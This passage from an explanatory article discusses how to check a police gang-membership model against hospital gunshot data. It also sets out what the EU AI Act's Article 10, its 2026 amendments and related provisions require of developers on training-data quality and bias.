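A developer can also compare the model's predictions with something police don't label, such as hospital admissions for gunshot wounds. Suppose, as before, that gang members have a 5 percent chance of being shot each year and everyone else has a 0.5 percent chance. If the recorded labels were right, about 75 people would be shot in District A and 104 in District B. But the districts actually have the same number of gang members, so hospitals would treat about 73 people from each. Chance is unlikely to produce a shortfall as large as the 31 in District B.

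This check can expose an error that every test on police labels would miss, but a mismatch could have other explanations. Gangs in District B may be less violent, or an outreach programme may have prevented shootings there. A match wouldn't prove the labels right either, since people who live near a feud can be shot without belonging to a gang. Hospitals may also reasonably refuse to share patients' names or addresses, since patients may avoid treatment if they fear that police will see their records.

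### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, sets the most detailed legal duties on training data. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must have suitable data practices that cover where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and how the developer labeled, cleaned and updated the data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors".

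Two other duties are especially relevant to gang databases. Developers must set out their assumptions about what the data measure, so they would have to state and defend the assumption that an entry indicates gang membership. They must also look for biases likely to harm people's safety or rights or cause illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. This happens when a model sends officers to a district where they then add more gang entries to the database.

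Article 10 does not require a provenance record for every label. A developer could describe a database's origin and purpose in a few pages without knowing who made any particular entry.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as policing. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

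A police model that predicts gang membership would probably count as high-risk under the Act. The closest example in the European Commission's guidance is a system that monitors online posts and flags people for possible extremist affiliation, which the guidance describes as profiling for law enforcement. The Act generally applies to systems sold or used in the EU, so it would not bind a California police department that built a model for its own use.

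Since February 2025, a separate ban has prohibited assessing someone's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A gang label based on clothes and companions would fit that description poorly.

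Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin. *Article 4a*, which the 2026 amendments added, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Developers of other systems may use such data on the same terms, but the article doesn't oblige them to check for bias.
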